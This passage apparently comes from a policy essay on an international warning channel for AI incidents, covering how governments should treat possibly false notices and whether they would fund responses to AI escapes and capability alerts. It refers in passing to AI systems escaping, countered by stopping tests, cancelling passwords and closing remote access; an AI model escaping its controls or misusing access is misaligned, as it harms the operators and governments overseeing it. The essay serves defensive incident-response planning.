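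The officials who suspect a trick have reason to, because a hostile government could send a false notice to make a rival shut its ports, or to learn from the reply what the rival's investigators had noticed. The design limits both risks. The notice asks for no information in return, and the supplier can check the times and passwords against its own logs. Closing remote access is expensive, so that step waits until testers from a third country have seen the evidence. The officials should still forward the notice to the supplier while they argue about motives, because checking a few log-ins takes almost no effort even if the notice is false. Contact offices therefore need a standing rule to forward first and investigate afterwards. The suspicious government cannot delay the other governments' alert, which still goes out at hour 18.

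### Whether governments would pay to act

The most serious objection is that none of this helps if governments will not spend money on the response. Past cases support this objection, including the bulletins on Somalia that went unheeded and the Ebola epidemic of 2026, which grew very large despite a fast alarm. A well-run desk that acknowledges warnings quickly might only keep a more precise record of such failures without preventing them.

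The objection is weaker than it looks for AI escapes, because the most useful responses are stopping a test, cancelling passwords and installing an update. These cost far less than famine relief, and most of the people paying for them would be protecting themselves.

For capability alerts, the objection largely holds. After Mythos, defenders had to repair thousands of flaws, many in free software that volunteers maintain. There were already too few of these maintainers, yet donations to open-source groups made up less than a twentieth of what Anthropic offered. Better warnings would not fix that shortage. A government that wants the alerts to matter would do well to fund the maintainers first, since their work is useful even if no alert comes.

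The channel could modestly improve the odds of payment by providing written acknowledgements that record the time and office. These would show afterwards who knew and when, making it harder for officials who waited to shift responsibility to one another. However, the donors to Somalia waited even though there was a record that they had been briefed.
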